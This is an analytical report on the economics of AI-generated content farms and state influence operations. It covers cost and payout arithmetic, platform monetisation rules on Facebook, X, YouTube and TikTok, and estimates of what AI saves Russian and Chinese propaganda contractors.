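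The academy taught students to find trending topics with ChatGPT and make AI videos about them, which is nearly free, but well over half the pages also paid for advertising. The business model continued after the farm was exposed. In May, Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror (2026) carried BBC findings on another page run from Sri Lanka, supposedly based in Yorkshire. One of its recent videos, of an elderly man crying over his pension, had 1.3 million views.

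The ghost creators spend far more on actors than on scripts. Chan's companies advertised for actors to read news commentary, with one posting offering $26 a video, and the scripts appear to come from language models. A script and a thumbnail image add about a dollar, so each video costs about $27. At $2 per thousand views, a video recovers that cost after 13,500 views. Several of the videos passed 250,000 views.

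Suppose the network's 13 channels each posted a video every other day for five months. The 975 videos would cost about $26,000, and 45 million views would cover that at a payout of only $0.58 per thousand, which makes the business look very profitable. It looks much worse if Chan really employed the 97 people he claimed. At $875 a month each, they would cost $85,000 a month, and the channels would need $9.40 per thousand views to cover that with 9 million views a month. He could have had other income to support them, since he also claimed 500 ghost creators and billions of views a month from promotional work for businesses. None of those numbers has outside support, and the political channels' views are only a tiny part of the billions he claimed.

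Content farms still use human actors partly because they are cheap. At Google's lowest video price, $26 buys eight minutes and 40 seconds of generated footage if no clips are rejected. Hiring a person to read to a camera for longer than that costs less than generating the same footage, although software that animates a single talking head may be cheaper still. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made video, also thought the real faces were there to avoid YouTube's labels for AI content.

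Chan denied taking money from campaigns or political clients, and later presented himself as a critic of socialists. But one of the actors had earlier fronted an anti-Trump channel, which stopped posting when fewer of its videos took off. The actor then reappeared on a pro-Trump channel, which Chan denied any connection to. The operation's income came from views, so it belongs with the content farms. It ended when YouTube closed 20 channels the day after the exposé, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026).

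Brown Brothers Media's figure of 50 million page views a month comes from a 2025 company announcement, and outsiders cannot check it without the sites' internal data. The company's readership figures also seem inconsistent. *Our Publications* reports more than 40 million monthly readers, while *Company News* reports just over 200 million for all of 2025, an average of about 17 million a month. Growth or a different way of counting could explain the gap.

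If the claims are accurate, 25 editors and writers at $875 a month each cost about $22,000 a month, which 50 million page views would cover if they earned $0.44 per thousand. The AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"* mentions writers in Southeast Asia, so a wage that low is plausible for some of the staff. At five times that wage, the views would have to earn $2.19 per thousand. Buying 5,000 articles a month from human writers at $15 each, the Chinese price that Williams and colleagues quoted, would cost $75,000 before editing.

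Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it took up generative AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that the more the company automated, the more websites it bought. A site with an established name brings readers through Google, so its purchase price is a distribution cost. Such sites became worth more to a buyer who could fill them with text at almost no expense, so part of the saving may have gone to the sellers. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, and that dependence was the main weakness in the company's finances. By 30 September 2026, after the investigation came out, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, reported that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

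### How many AI-written news sites there are

NewsGuard's latest count, from March 2026, is 3,006 "AI Content Farm" sites in 16 languages. The company runs articles through detection software from Pangram Labs, and its analysts then review the results to remove false positives. A site qualifies if machines write a substantial part of its content, it does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume human journalists wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the running tally by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues on NewsGuard's site, adds a fourth criterion, strong evidence that the content is published without significant human oversight.

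The tally is an imperfect count of commercial content farms. It includes 358 sites (12%) that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. Excluding them leaves 2,648. The tally also misses farms that operate on Facebook or YouTube and have no website.

NewsGuard said its list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. That pace must be recent, because a year of it would have added at least 3,600 sites, more than the entire list. New sites may be appearing faster, or the new software may be finding old ones. If the pace has continued, the list would hold between 5,600 and 7,300 sites by early December 2026.

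*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a separate count of more than 15,000 sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. Neither count is complete, and an analyst should compare a count only with an earlier one made by the same method.

### Free entry

The number of content farms can grow without farming becoming more profitable. When almost anybody can start a farm (economists call this free entry), high profits attract newcomers, who compete for the same viewers until a typical post earns only what it costs to make.

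Let *n* be the number of posts that all farms publish in a month, *V* the views those posts receive between them, *r* the payout per thousand views and *c* the full cost of a post, including the operator's time. New posts keep arriving until

*rV* / (1,000*n*) = *c*.

Suppose *V* is 100 million views, *r* is $1 per thousand views and *c* is $0.44, the average cost of a human-written post in Musser's study. Farms publish 227,000 posts, which get 440 views each, and take in $100,000 between them. If AI cuts the cost per post to $0.10 and total views stay the same, farms publish a million posts, 4.4 times as many, but each gets only 100 views and the farms still take in $100,000.

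Farms' total views can grow, because farms can take attention from newspapers, hobby sites and people's friends. If every fourfold rise in posts doubles the views that farms receive, entry goes much further. Posts rise about 19-fold, views rise 4.4-fold, and the farms' combined income reaches $440,000. The average post still gets 100 views and earns $0.10, and the typical farm earns no more per hour of work than before.

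Recent data fit this second version. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from DoubleVerify, a firm that measures online advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of sites with low-quality AI content was more than five times what it had been a year earlier, and their total traffic had quadrupled. Traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth. Requests to fill advertising slots on such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September, so this group of sites was growing quickly overall.

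The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The average could fall without any existing farm losing readers, since thousands of tiny new sites would also lower it. A request for an advertisement doesn't mean that anybody bought the slot. DoubleVerify and NewsGuard also sell services that help advertisers avoid poor sites, which gives them an interest in reporting large numbers.

Averages also hide how unequal the rewards are. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network in which some channels had more than a million subscribers and one had 13. Individual videos drew anything from hundreds of views to millions. When results vary this much, cheaper generation lets an operator make more attempts at a hit. The Chinese video makers in the ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) treated clips as disposable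 experiments and dropped formats that failed. Typical creators could make more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month. At 50 videos a week, that is about 12 to 32 Australian dollars a video, but those who reported good incomes may not be typical.

Newcomers can even push the usual income below cost for a while, because they see the winners, some of whom sell courses, but not the abandoned pages. Course sellers earn from each new entrant, while everybody else faces the extra competition. Lasting profits have to come from something newcomers cannot copy quickly, such as a large following or a news site that Google already trusts.

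### Why low-quality content gains most

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) uses a general-equilibrium model, which solves for the choices of everyone in the market together, to explain why content farms would gain ground on honest newsrooms even though cheaper AI helps both. In the model, a single platform first decides how strictly to moderate and how widely to show each type of content. Producers then decide how much to make, and consumers decide whether checking what they read is worth the effort.

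Producers combine AI, *K*, with skilled labour, *L*. Output of each type of content is

*Q* = *A*[*δK*^*ρ* + (1 − *δ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*),

where *A* is productivity and *δ* is the weight on AI. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which measures how readily producers replace one input with the other when relative prices change. Zhang and Zhang assume that it is above 1 for low-quality content, where AI can take over the work, and below 1 for high-quality content, where AI helps a reporter who still has to do the reporting.

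In an example with made-up values, *δ* is 0.5 for both types of content, AI and labour start at the same price, and the elasticity is 2 for low-quality content and 0.5 for high-quality content. A 90% fall in the price of AI then cuts the cost of low-quality content by 82% and that of high-quality content by 57%. A further 90% fall brings the total reductions to 98% and 70%. As AI gets still cheaper, the cost of low-quality content approaches zero, but the cost of high-quality content can never fall by more than 75%, because reporters still have to be paid. In the full model, cheaper AI raises the supply of low-quality content and its share of attention, and lowers social welfare.

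The result depends heavily on the assumption about substitution. That assumption fits a farm that publishes whatever the machine produces, such as the YouTube network in DFRLab's study, where one channel left a chatbot's framing text in its video descriptions. It fits poorly for a farm that checks every post, because nearly all the cost of a short post is then the checker's time. The asymmetry also requires AI to already be cheap relative to labour. If AI were more expensive than labour in the example, with equal weights, the same price cut would at first help high-quality content more. AI is easily cheap enough for text today, but this is less certain for long video.

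Two other assumptions affect who gains. Zhang and Zhang fix the set of producers, so low-quality output grows only because existing producers make more. Their platform also pays a constant amount per unit of content at a given level of exposure, so income per post does not fall as total volume rises. The model can therefore explain why farms expand relative to newsrooms, but an analyst has to add free entry to estimate what an individual farm earns.

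The platform's choices matter more than either. In the model, a producer's profit on a unit of content is (1 − *θ*)*ργ* − *c*, where *θ* is the platform's share of advertising income, *ρ* now stands for advertising income per unit of exposure, *γ* is the exposure the platform grants and *c* is the cost. Halving *γ* halves the farm's income from each post. A farm whose posts already cost next to nothing can't make up the loss by cutting generation costs further.

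## Trace how platform payment rules change what farms make

In the break-even rule, a post's income depends on the payout rate, which Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X set themselves. They also decide which formats earn money and who may apply for payment. New terms can stop a profitable kind of post from earning anything, however little it costs to generate.

### How to read a payment change

Five questions help an analyst assess a change in the terms:

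- What did the platform pay for before?
- What does it pay for now?
- Who qualifies?
- What did farms do next?
- What else changed at the same time?

Suppose Facebook starts paying page owners in one country, and a year later researchers count 300 AI image pages run from there instead of 100. Better image generators may have caused some or all of the growth. A similar country where Facebook pays nobody gives an idea of how many pages would have appeared anyway. If that country went from 100 pages to 180, the estimated effect of the payments is

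(300 − 100) − (180 − 100) = 120 pages.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the payments, which is doubtful if one of them has more people teaching the trade. Without the comparison, the 200 extra pages show only that farms grew after the payments began. Timing can still rule out some explanations, because a farm that changed its format months before anybody knew of a rule was not responding to it.

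### From website advertising to Facebook's bonus

In 2016, farms on Facebook posted links to invented stories and made their money from ads on the websites where those stories appeared. Veles, a town in North Macedonia, became famous for this during that year's US presidential election, when young people there ran pro-Trump sites for the ad income. Americans also made money this way. Jestin Coler, who ran hoax sites for nearly a decade, told Silverman (2025), in *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content*, that they earned five figures a month.

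Facebook didn't pay these farms, but it sent them readers. It began acting against hoaxes in late 2016 and has since made links to stories less visible, which weakened the business. SpaceXMania, a site of invented celebrity stories, got more than half of its traffic from Facebook. It made between $500 and $1,500 a month from web ads in early 2025, according to a man who said he worked with its owner. That is far below Coler's figure, but the two operators may differ in skill, number of sites or honesty, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of Facebook's changes.

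Facebook's performance bonus made the website unnecessary, because it paid invited account holders directly for photos, text posts and videos. According to Meta's *Helping creators earn from more types of content* (2024), the company announced on 29 February 2024 that it was removing the monthly limit on earnings and opening the bonus to ten more countries, including the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia. Account holders in six countries, including the United States, Britain and India, could already be invited.

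Koebler's 404 Media investigation, *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (2024), found operators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines making money from bizarre AI images. They learned how from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. One teacher, Gyan Abhishek, showed his Hindi-speaking viewers a page with 112,000 followers that posted AI images of emaciated people, natural disasters and starving children. A picture of a man being eaten by bugs had received 700 likes within a few hours. Abhishek put the rate at $100 per 1,000 likes and said the picture must have earned $100.

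At Abhishek's own rate it would have earned $70, though he had a reason to exaggerate, since he was encouraging people to copy the page. A usable image costs about $0.17, including a minute of checking, so even at a hundredth of his rate it would pay for itself after 170 likes. The bonus rewarded reactions, which a shocking picture can get without a story, a translator or a click through to a website. Abhishek also recommended targeting American viewers because their views paid more, which supports the idea that farms choose audiences by country for the money.

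Koebler's investigation shows why operators chose these images, but not how many would have posted them anyway. Differences in Meta's terms between countries could help estimate that. In India, Meta only lifted the monthly limit, while in the Philippines it lifted the limit and opened the programme at the same time. In a country outside the programme, it did neither. The growth of AI image pages in India, minus the growth in the excluded country, would estimate the effect of lifting the limit, and the growth in the Philippines, minus the growth in India, would estimate the effect of opening the programme.

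Vietnam shows a weakness in this method. Meta did not include it in the list of 16 countries in February, yet Koebler found Facebook paying operators there by August. Meta may have added Vietnam between those dates, or the operators may have earned through accounts registered elsewhere. If they used foreign accounts, some pages in the "excluded" country were earning too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

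### Facebook Content Monetisation and the end of US fact-checking

In October 2024 Meta began merging the bonus with two schemes that paid for videos. Meta promised the same payout model for the merged programme, Facebook Content Monetisation, in *Earn Money from More of your Content* (2024). But people whom Meta had paid only for videos could now also earn from photos and text, which are much cheaper to generate. That affected many of them, since only about a third of paid creators were earning from more than one scheme, according to Meta's *Monetize More Content with Facebook's New Streamlined Program* (2024). Meta first invited a million creators. It closed the old schemes on 31 August 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook ends Reels Bonus program but offers new monetisation options*.

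Meta had paid creators more than $2 billion in the year before the merger. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that went to content farms, but even 1% would have been more than $20 million.

In January 2025, before the programme was open to everybody, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States that spring. Its policy was not to pay for posts that its fact-checkers labelled false, and Silverman pointed out that this policy would have no effect in the United States once nobody applied the labels. Meta planned to rely instead on user-written corrections called Community Notes, but its spokesperson did not clarify whether a post with a note could still earn money. Coler thought the hoax trade could come back "like overnight".

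Farms that invent headlines had more to gain from this than farms that post images. A headline about Elon Musk buying a television network can be checked, but a picture of a starving child usually makes no factual claim, so fact-checkers had rarely touched such images. Silverman and ProPublica, the investigative newsroom he worked for, found 95 pages that regularly posted made-up headlines. The pages had 7.7 million followers in total, and most had managers outside the United States. Meta then removed 81 of them for using fake accounts or posing as American, so a hoax page could still be removed under other rules.

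In July 2025 Meta also began temporarily suspending payments to accounts that repeatedly copy other people's posts and reducing those accounts' reach. This gives farms a reason to use more AI. The man behind Britain Today copied protest footage from TikTok for free. A generated eight-second clip costs about $0.65, but it doesn't reuse any particular person's video, so a rule against copying doesn't fit it well.

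*Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) credits Meta's efforts with roughly doubling both the views of original reels (short videos) and the time people spent watching them between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Comparing the same half of each year removes seasonal effects, but there is no control group. If views of copied reels doubled too, the balance between original and copied content did not change. Meta was still clarifying what it counted as original in March 2026, when it published *Supporting Creators Who Post Original Content on Facebook*. If a reel that a farm generated from scratch counts as original, some of the extra views went to farms.

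Within about a year, Meta merged its payment schemes, ended US fact-checking and penalised copying, while image and video generators kept improving. Comparing 2024 with 2025 therefore cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### X pays for a different kind of view

When X began sharing ad revenue in 2023, it paid creators for ads shown in the replies to their posts, according to YugaTech's *X (formerly Twitter) launches ads revenue sharing program for creators*. A post that started an argument could therefore earn more than one that people read without replying. In January 2026 X doubled the pool for creator payments and attributed the increase to growth in paid subscriptions, according to The Mainstream's *X rolls out expanded monetization push and major rewards for creators* (2026). Seven months later it closed the scheme to newcomers, and existing members stopped earning on 7 September.

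X said it would begin letting members apply for its successor on 8 September. Under X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, only views by paying subscribers in the main feed count, and each subscriber counts once per post. X does not pay for posts that:

- copy or merely compile other people's work
- contain disinformation
- carry a Community Note that users rated helpful
- deal only with how to make money on X
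- were created or posted "using automated means"

Read literally, X's exclusion of automated posts covers much of what a content farm makes with AI, though X would have to decide whether it applies to text a person pastes from a chatbot. The restriction on whose views count may matter more, because X can apply it without judging the content. A farm now earns nothing from viewers who don't pay for X, even if it has millions of them.

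X also limits the programme to residents of certain countries. People in Vietnam, Cambodia, Sri Lanka and North Macedonia can apply, while people in Pakistan, Russia and China cannot. The list would exclude the operator of Britain Today but not the Cambodian or Sri Lankan networks.

Since March 2026, X has suspended payments for 90 days to anyone who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it. A second violation ends the payments permanently. Farms that disclose this can still earn money, so the rule may change how they label war videos more than how many they make.

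X can change or cancel the programme at any time, which makes it an unreliable source of income for a farm that has wages to pay. X planned to open it in stages from 8 September 2026, so it is too early to judge how farms will respond to the new terms.

### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube pays channel owners through its Partner Programme. Its best-known step against mass production, on 15 July 2025, was mostly a change of name. YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos, which it said had never been eligible. PPC Land reported at the time that using AI tools did not affect eligibility. Comparing YouTube farms before and after that date therefore measures the effect of publicity, and perhaps of stricter enforcement, but not of a new rule.

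The wording changed more in 2026. In June, YouTube still defined inauthentic content partly as content "easily replicable at scale", which cheap generation makes true of almost anything. The newer text instead bars three kinds of content from earning:

- generic or repetitive videos, including AI videos made from unoriginal templates
- videos that rely on shock, deception or emotional manipulation to get views
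- AI personas that inform viewers about sensitive subjects such as health, finance, law and politics

TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) dates the changes to 16 July. According to Net Influencer, Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, told creators that the changes only explained existing policy in more detail. The effect depends largely on how reviewers apply the policy. They cannot watch every video, so they look at factors such as a channel's main theme and its newest and most-viewed videos.

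A new account also earns nothing until it passes the platform's entry threshold. The table uses YouTube's current terms, the terms it has announced for 2027, X's 2023 terms and the terms of TikTok's Creator Rewards Programme. The X terms come from TechSpot and the TikTok terms from The Daily Dot.

| Programme | Followers needed | Audience needed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, now | 1,000 | 4,000 hours of viewing in a year, or 10 million views of Shorts (short videos) in 90 days |
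| YouTube, from February 2027 | 1,000 | 8,000 hours of viewing in a year, or 20 million views of Shorts in 90 days |
| X, 2023 | 500 | 15 million impressions in three months |
| X, since September 2026 | 500, all verified | 500,000 impressions from verified users in the main feed in 90 days |
| TikTok | 10,000 | 100,000 views in 30 days |

A single successful video is enough to meet YouTube's higher requirement for viewing time. If 250,000 people each watch for two minutes, the total is about 8,300 hours, and several of the ghost creators' videos had more views than that. Farms that make short videos will find another change harder to deal with. From February 2027, channels already in the programme will also need 10 million Shorts views every 90 days to earn from Shorts. A farm that gets 20 million views in that period will earn nothing from Shorts if the views are split evenly across ten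 channels, but it will qualify if they are all on one. Farms will therefore have less reason to spread their output over many small channels, but small honest channels will lose their Shorts income too.

In *YOUTUBE KILLS THE VIRAL MONEY MACHINE*, Louderback interprets the higher thresholds partly as a response to low-quality AI content. YouTube says it raised them because the platform has grown.

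TikTok's old Creator Fund paid $0.02 to $0.04 per thousand views, according to PPC Land. At $0.03, an eight-second generated clip that cost $0.65 needed about 22,000 views to break even. The Creator Rewards Programme, which replaced the fund, pays only for videos longer than a minute. Filling that minute with eight generated clips would cost about $5.20, whereas a minute of synthetic speech over three generated images costs about $0.77. The length rule therefore gives farms a reason to make narrated slideshows until video gets much cheaper.

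### The AI "news" channels about US states

Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia*, published in August 2026, describes YouTube channels that posted sensational AI-made stories about the economic collapse of Democratic-run states. One channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, and President Trump shared two of its clips. Another, New York Reports, got nearly 300,000 views for a video claiming that Wells Fargo was abandoning California for Florida. At the ghost creators' rough payout of $1 to $11 per thousand views, that video would have earned $300 to $3,300 if the channel was in the Partner Programme.

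Outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube pays a channel. Ads don't settle the matter, because YouTube also runs them on videos from channels outside the programme. DFRLab saw ads on videos from the 26 war-news channels it studied but could not determine whether the operators received any of the money. Twenty-three of the channels were still active in March 2026, eight months after YouTube's clarification on mass production. YouTube may still have been paying them, or the operators may have had other reasons to continue, such as the hope of selling the channels later.

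Semafor noticed that many of the channels about US states drew few views and soon stopped posting. The operators may have given up because YouTube refused to pay them, or because few people wanted to watch.

Removals are easier to observe than payment decisions, and several of them followed a report from outside:

- After Semafor asked about New York Reports and similar accounts, YouTube removed them under its spam policy.
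- The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it had worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed.
- In December 2025 YouTube removed political channels that the Guardian had flagged, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) recorded.
- YouTube suspended most of the channels in DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) while the researchers were still investigating.

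The Next Web made the same point about the ghost creators, whom YouTube removed only after Semafor exposed them. But journalists naturally find the channels that YouTube's filters missed. YouTube removed 1.6 million accounts for spam in 2025, far more than reporters could have flagged. It also removed or emptied 16 leading AI channels with more than 35 million combined subscribers, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*.

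Even so, the video-editing company Kapwing found that more than 20% of the videos YouTube shows to new users are low-quality AI content. The Next Web notes that the spam rule, which concerns volume and authenticity rather than accuracy, has also caught creators who don't show their faces but never used AI.

### Who loses when the payments stop

For some operators, platform payments are the whole business. One maker of AI videos told Michigan Public (2025) that YouTube had paid him $9,000 in his best month, more than he could expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job after graduating. To receive that money, he needed an approved channel and an account with AdSense, Google's payment system for publishers. X also requires its payment company, Stripe, to verify each creator's identity. That check may deter some operators, as the $1 fee for voice cloning seems to have done in India. It can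 also help a platform refuse operators who return with a new account.

Losing one account ends the business only if a replacement is not worth building. Suppose it costs a farm *K* to bring a channel up to the payment threshold. The channel then earns *m* a month and costs *c* a month to run. If the payments last *L* months on average, the farm makes a profit when

*L* > *K* / (*m* − *c*).

In an invented example, a channel costs $500 to build, earns $300 a month and costs $100 a month to run, so it breaks even after 2.5 months. If cheaper generation cuts the building cost to $200 and the running cost to $40, it breaks even after about 0.8 months. The platform then has to catch each channel about three times as fast to make farming unprofitable.

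A higher entry threshold works against this. If it doubled the building cost from $200 to $400, the channel would have to last 1.5 months. Withholding money can have a larger effect. When a channel breaks YouTube's payment rules, YouTube may keep earnings it has not yet paid out. If the farm loses its last month's income, the condition becomes *L* > (*K* + *m*) / (*m* − *c*), and the channel has to last 1.9 months even without a higher threshold.

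Other actors lose much less. SpaceXMania was not in Facebook's payment programme, so Facebook could hurt it only by reducing its traffic or removing its pages. The Cambodian network earns money from Google advertising on its own websites, so it is Google that can cut off that income. A payment ban alone would make little difference to an influence-for-hire firm, though platforms can still remove its accounts.

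Partisans may continue to post without pay. Silverman spoke to the woman who ran the Facebook page NO Filter Seeking Truth, which told followers that US immigration officials were offering $750 for each illegal immigrant reported to them. Meta had already barred the page from earning because it had shared so much false information. She kept posting, but she probably still wanted the money, since she called the end of fact-checking "great information".

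Platform payment rules don't affect state operations that never sought payment. YouTube has stopped paying Russian state-funded channels and channels linked to AdSense accounts in Russia, and X excludes accounts belonging to governments and political organisations from payment. These rules keep platform money from open state media, but they don't affect state-run accounts posing as private citizens. Covert operators also have good reason not to apply for payment, since they would have to provide a real identity.

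The ban could affect a state indirectly if it hires content farms or influencers that also depend on platform payments. They might charge the state more to make up for lost income, or they might take on more political work because they need the money. The second outcome would make the ban counterproductive.

### Do farms just move elsewhere?

A common objection to payment bans is that farms will switch platform or format, and some clearly do. The ghost creators may have used human actors to get round YouTube's AI labels, and Tani found an actor on New York Reports, a channel that had previously used AI narration and avatars. The network was already attracting viewers in the spring, so the operators were not reacting to the wording about AI personas that YouTube published in July. Clips from New York Reports also stayed on TikTok after YouTube removed the channel.

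Caleb Chan, who ran the ghost creators, wrote on X that he had lost 95% of his channels in January but was too diversified for that to matter. In April he posted that he had more than 106 YouTube accounts. If both posts are from the same year, he rebuilt much of his network in three months. DFRLab also saw new channels with the same signs of AI production appear as others in the network it studied became unavailable.

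PPC Land describes operators in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and Pakistan who work on several platforms at once. A ban on one platform therefore removes only one of their sources of income. Some translate successful videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for Western audiences.

Moving to another platform can still reduce a farm's income. Facebook pays for photos and text, while YouTube's Partner Programme and TikTok's rewards pay for video, so a farm that makes only images cannot just reuse its stock there. A farm that moves also usually loses its followers and has to meet a new entry threshold. The payout rate may be much lower too. The rough estimates in the previous section were $0.02 per thousand views for AI Holocaust images and at least $1 for the ghost creators' videos. At those rates, a farm that switched from the videos to the images would need at least 50 times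 as many views for the same income.

The evidence that farms move also comes mostly from farms that survived. Operators who give up leave little for researchers to find, so case studies will overstate how often farms recover. Camille François of Columbia University and her co-authors are more optimistic, arguing in a report quoted by Semafor that modest changes to ranking, payment thresholds or eligibility can change what creators make without a ban on AI content. Facebook's history partly supports them, since farms there moved from links to photos as the money did. But they kept producing hoaxes, and ProPublica still found pages run from North Macedonia in 2025.

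To measure how much farms lose by moving, researchers would have to follow operators instead of channels. Riddance AI linked the ghost creators' channels through shared music, phrases and websites, and it could look for the same signs on TikTok, Facebook and X now that YouTube has closed those channels. Suppose the network had nine million views a month on YouTube at $2 per thousand and reappeared on TikTok with six million at $0.50. Its audience would fall by a third, but its monthly income would fall from $18,000 to $3,000. View counts alone would suggest that the ban had mostly failed, even though the operator might no longer be able to pay the actors.

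## Estimate what a state operation saves, and what it does with the savings

State operations mostly fall under the fixed-budget rule, so the analyst needs to know what share of their budgets goes to generating content. Governments don't publish these budgets, but leaks from Russian contractors contain enough prices for a rough estimate.

### Where the money goes

In 2014 the Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million and around 600 staff. Paying that many people the hourly wages it advertised would have cost between $3.3 million and $11 million a year, so pay probably took most of the budget. If 70% of the budget went to people writing posts, and AI cut the cost of writing each post by 78%, the agency could have published 2.2 times as many posts for the same money. But some of the 600 must have managed others, designed pictures or looked after computers. If writers received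 only 35% of the budget, the agency could have published about 1.4 times as many.

Later Russian operations paid more for access to other people's audiences. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) analyses 76 leaked documents from a network that calls itself the Company. Its managers used to work for Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Internet Research Agency and the Wagner Group. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was supervising it by the end of 2023. The Company's budget for January to October 2024 was about 7.3 million. Peruchon and Layan give the currency once as euros and once as dollars. They put monthly spending at about $750,000. By May 2024 the Company had 98 operatives in St Petersburg, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

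In many months the Company spent more than $300,000 to get articles published. It paid up to $600 for an article in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for one about Libya. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, received $50 an article, and three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. Most of this money buys space in a publication that already has readers, so it is a distribution cost. If writing the article about Libya cost $15, the rate a Chinese content service charged, free text would cut its price by 0.15%.

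The table estimates what AI could save the Company under three assumptions about how much work it takes over. Each row assumes that 10% of the $300,000 pays for writing and that AI makes the work 90% cheaper.

| Work that AI takes over | Monthly cost of that work | Share of the budget | Monthly saving | Output on the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the placed articles | $30,000 | 4% | $27,000 | 1.04 times |
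| That writing, plus the analysts' work | $180,000 | 24% | $162,000 | 1.3 times |
| That writing, plus everything else except placement | $480,000 | 64% | $432,000 | 2.4 times |

The middle row uses the Company's 34 analysts, who monitored 15 countries and made up about a third of its staff. The bottom row is a ceiling that no operation would reach, because much of the other money pays for people who travel, meet politicians and recruit journalists. The Company also ordered racist mugs for a South African opposition leader's birthday to embarrass the party. A realistic range is therefore 1.04 to 1.3, well below the 2.6 that a content farm with a generation share of 0.8 could reach. In dollars, though, even the smallest saving is more than twice the $11,500 a month that the Sri Lankan network's pages probably earned.

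The Company handled part of its budget in cash, so the records may be incomplete. Any missing payments probably went to people and media outlets, which would make content generation an even smaller share of the budget.

### Where money cannot buy enough writers

China's best-documented contractor is GoLaxy, a company that analyses public opinion. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly. The Record reports that the company employed nearly 1,000 people, and The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) gives an August 2022 valuation of $44.2 million.

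Neither number measures spending on influence work. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) reports that the Academy creates companies like GoLaxy, which sell products to state bodies, and that many of these companies also have ordinary commercial business. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) adds that Chinese military and intelligence units rarely disclose what they buy. An analyst therefore cannot calculate what share of GoLaxy's spending goes to generating content, and should not treat its payroll as the cost of a propaganda campaign.

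Leaked GoLaxy files describe AI personas that adapt their messages to an audience and can imitate real people. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that the company allegedly used these personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. GoLaxy also kept profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, according to the files. The company has denied the claims.

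A New York Times report in the AI Incident Database traces the leak to an employee unhappy about pay and conditions. Most of the dated files come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The files also mention the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which was too late for it to have written anything for either campaign, so GoLaxy must have used other tools or people. Ohlberg also cites researchers who found that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns.

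AI may save China little money on domestic online comments. Government employees write many of them, and the Communist Youth League organises a network of 20 million part-time volunteers. Ohlberg found that the software sold to manage commenters still relies heavily on people, while fully autonomous systems are mostly still being tested.

Operations aimed at foreign audiences are short of people who write the language well. The fixed-budget rule assumes that more money always buys more writers, which may not be true here. An operation that can find only ten good Portuguese writers can publish only what those ten write, however large its budget. If a language model lets staff who know no Portuguese do the same work, output can grow far more than the generation share implies. Anthropic saw something similar in intelligence work, where an operator who knew no Arabic and was aligned with the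 Chinese government used Claude to approach potential informants in Syrian dialect.

### Contractors report on their own work

A government that hires a contractor can count comments, articles and accounts, but it can rarely tell whether they changed anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise says that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. If the government pays for reported activity, the contractor has a reason to produce volume whether or not it persuades anybody.

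Suppose a ministry pays a contractor $0.50 each for a million comments. If people write them, at Musser's average cost of $0.44 each, the contractor makes $60,000. If AI drafts them and a person checks them, at $0.10 each, it makes $400,000. The ministry still pays $500,000 for a million comments, so the contractor keeps the entire saving. If rival firms then bid the price down to $0.12, the same $500,000 buys about 4.2 million comments.

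China's market makes the second outcome more likely for routine work, because Ohlberg describes many competing vendors and no dominant one. The Russian contractor Social Design Agency seems to depend more on personal connections. VSquare reports, based on leaked files, that senior officials in Russia's presidential administration directed the agency's operations and had power over its budget. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes a later leak that includes the agency's proposals for operations against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries. A contractor that proposes the work, carries it out and reports the results has little reason to mention failure.

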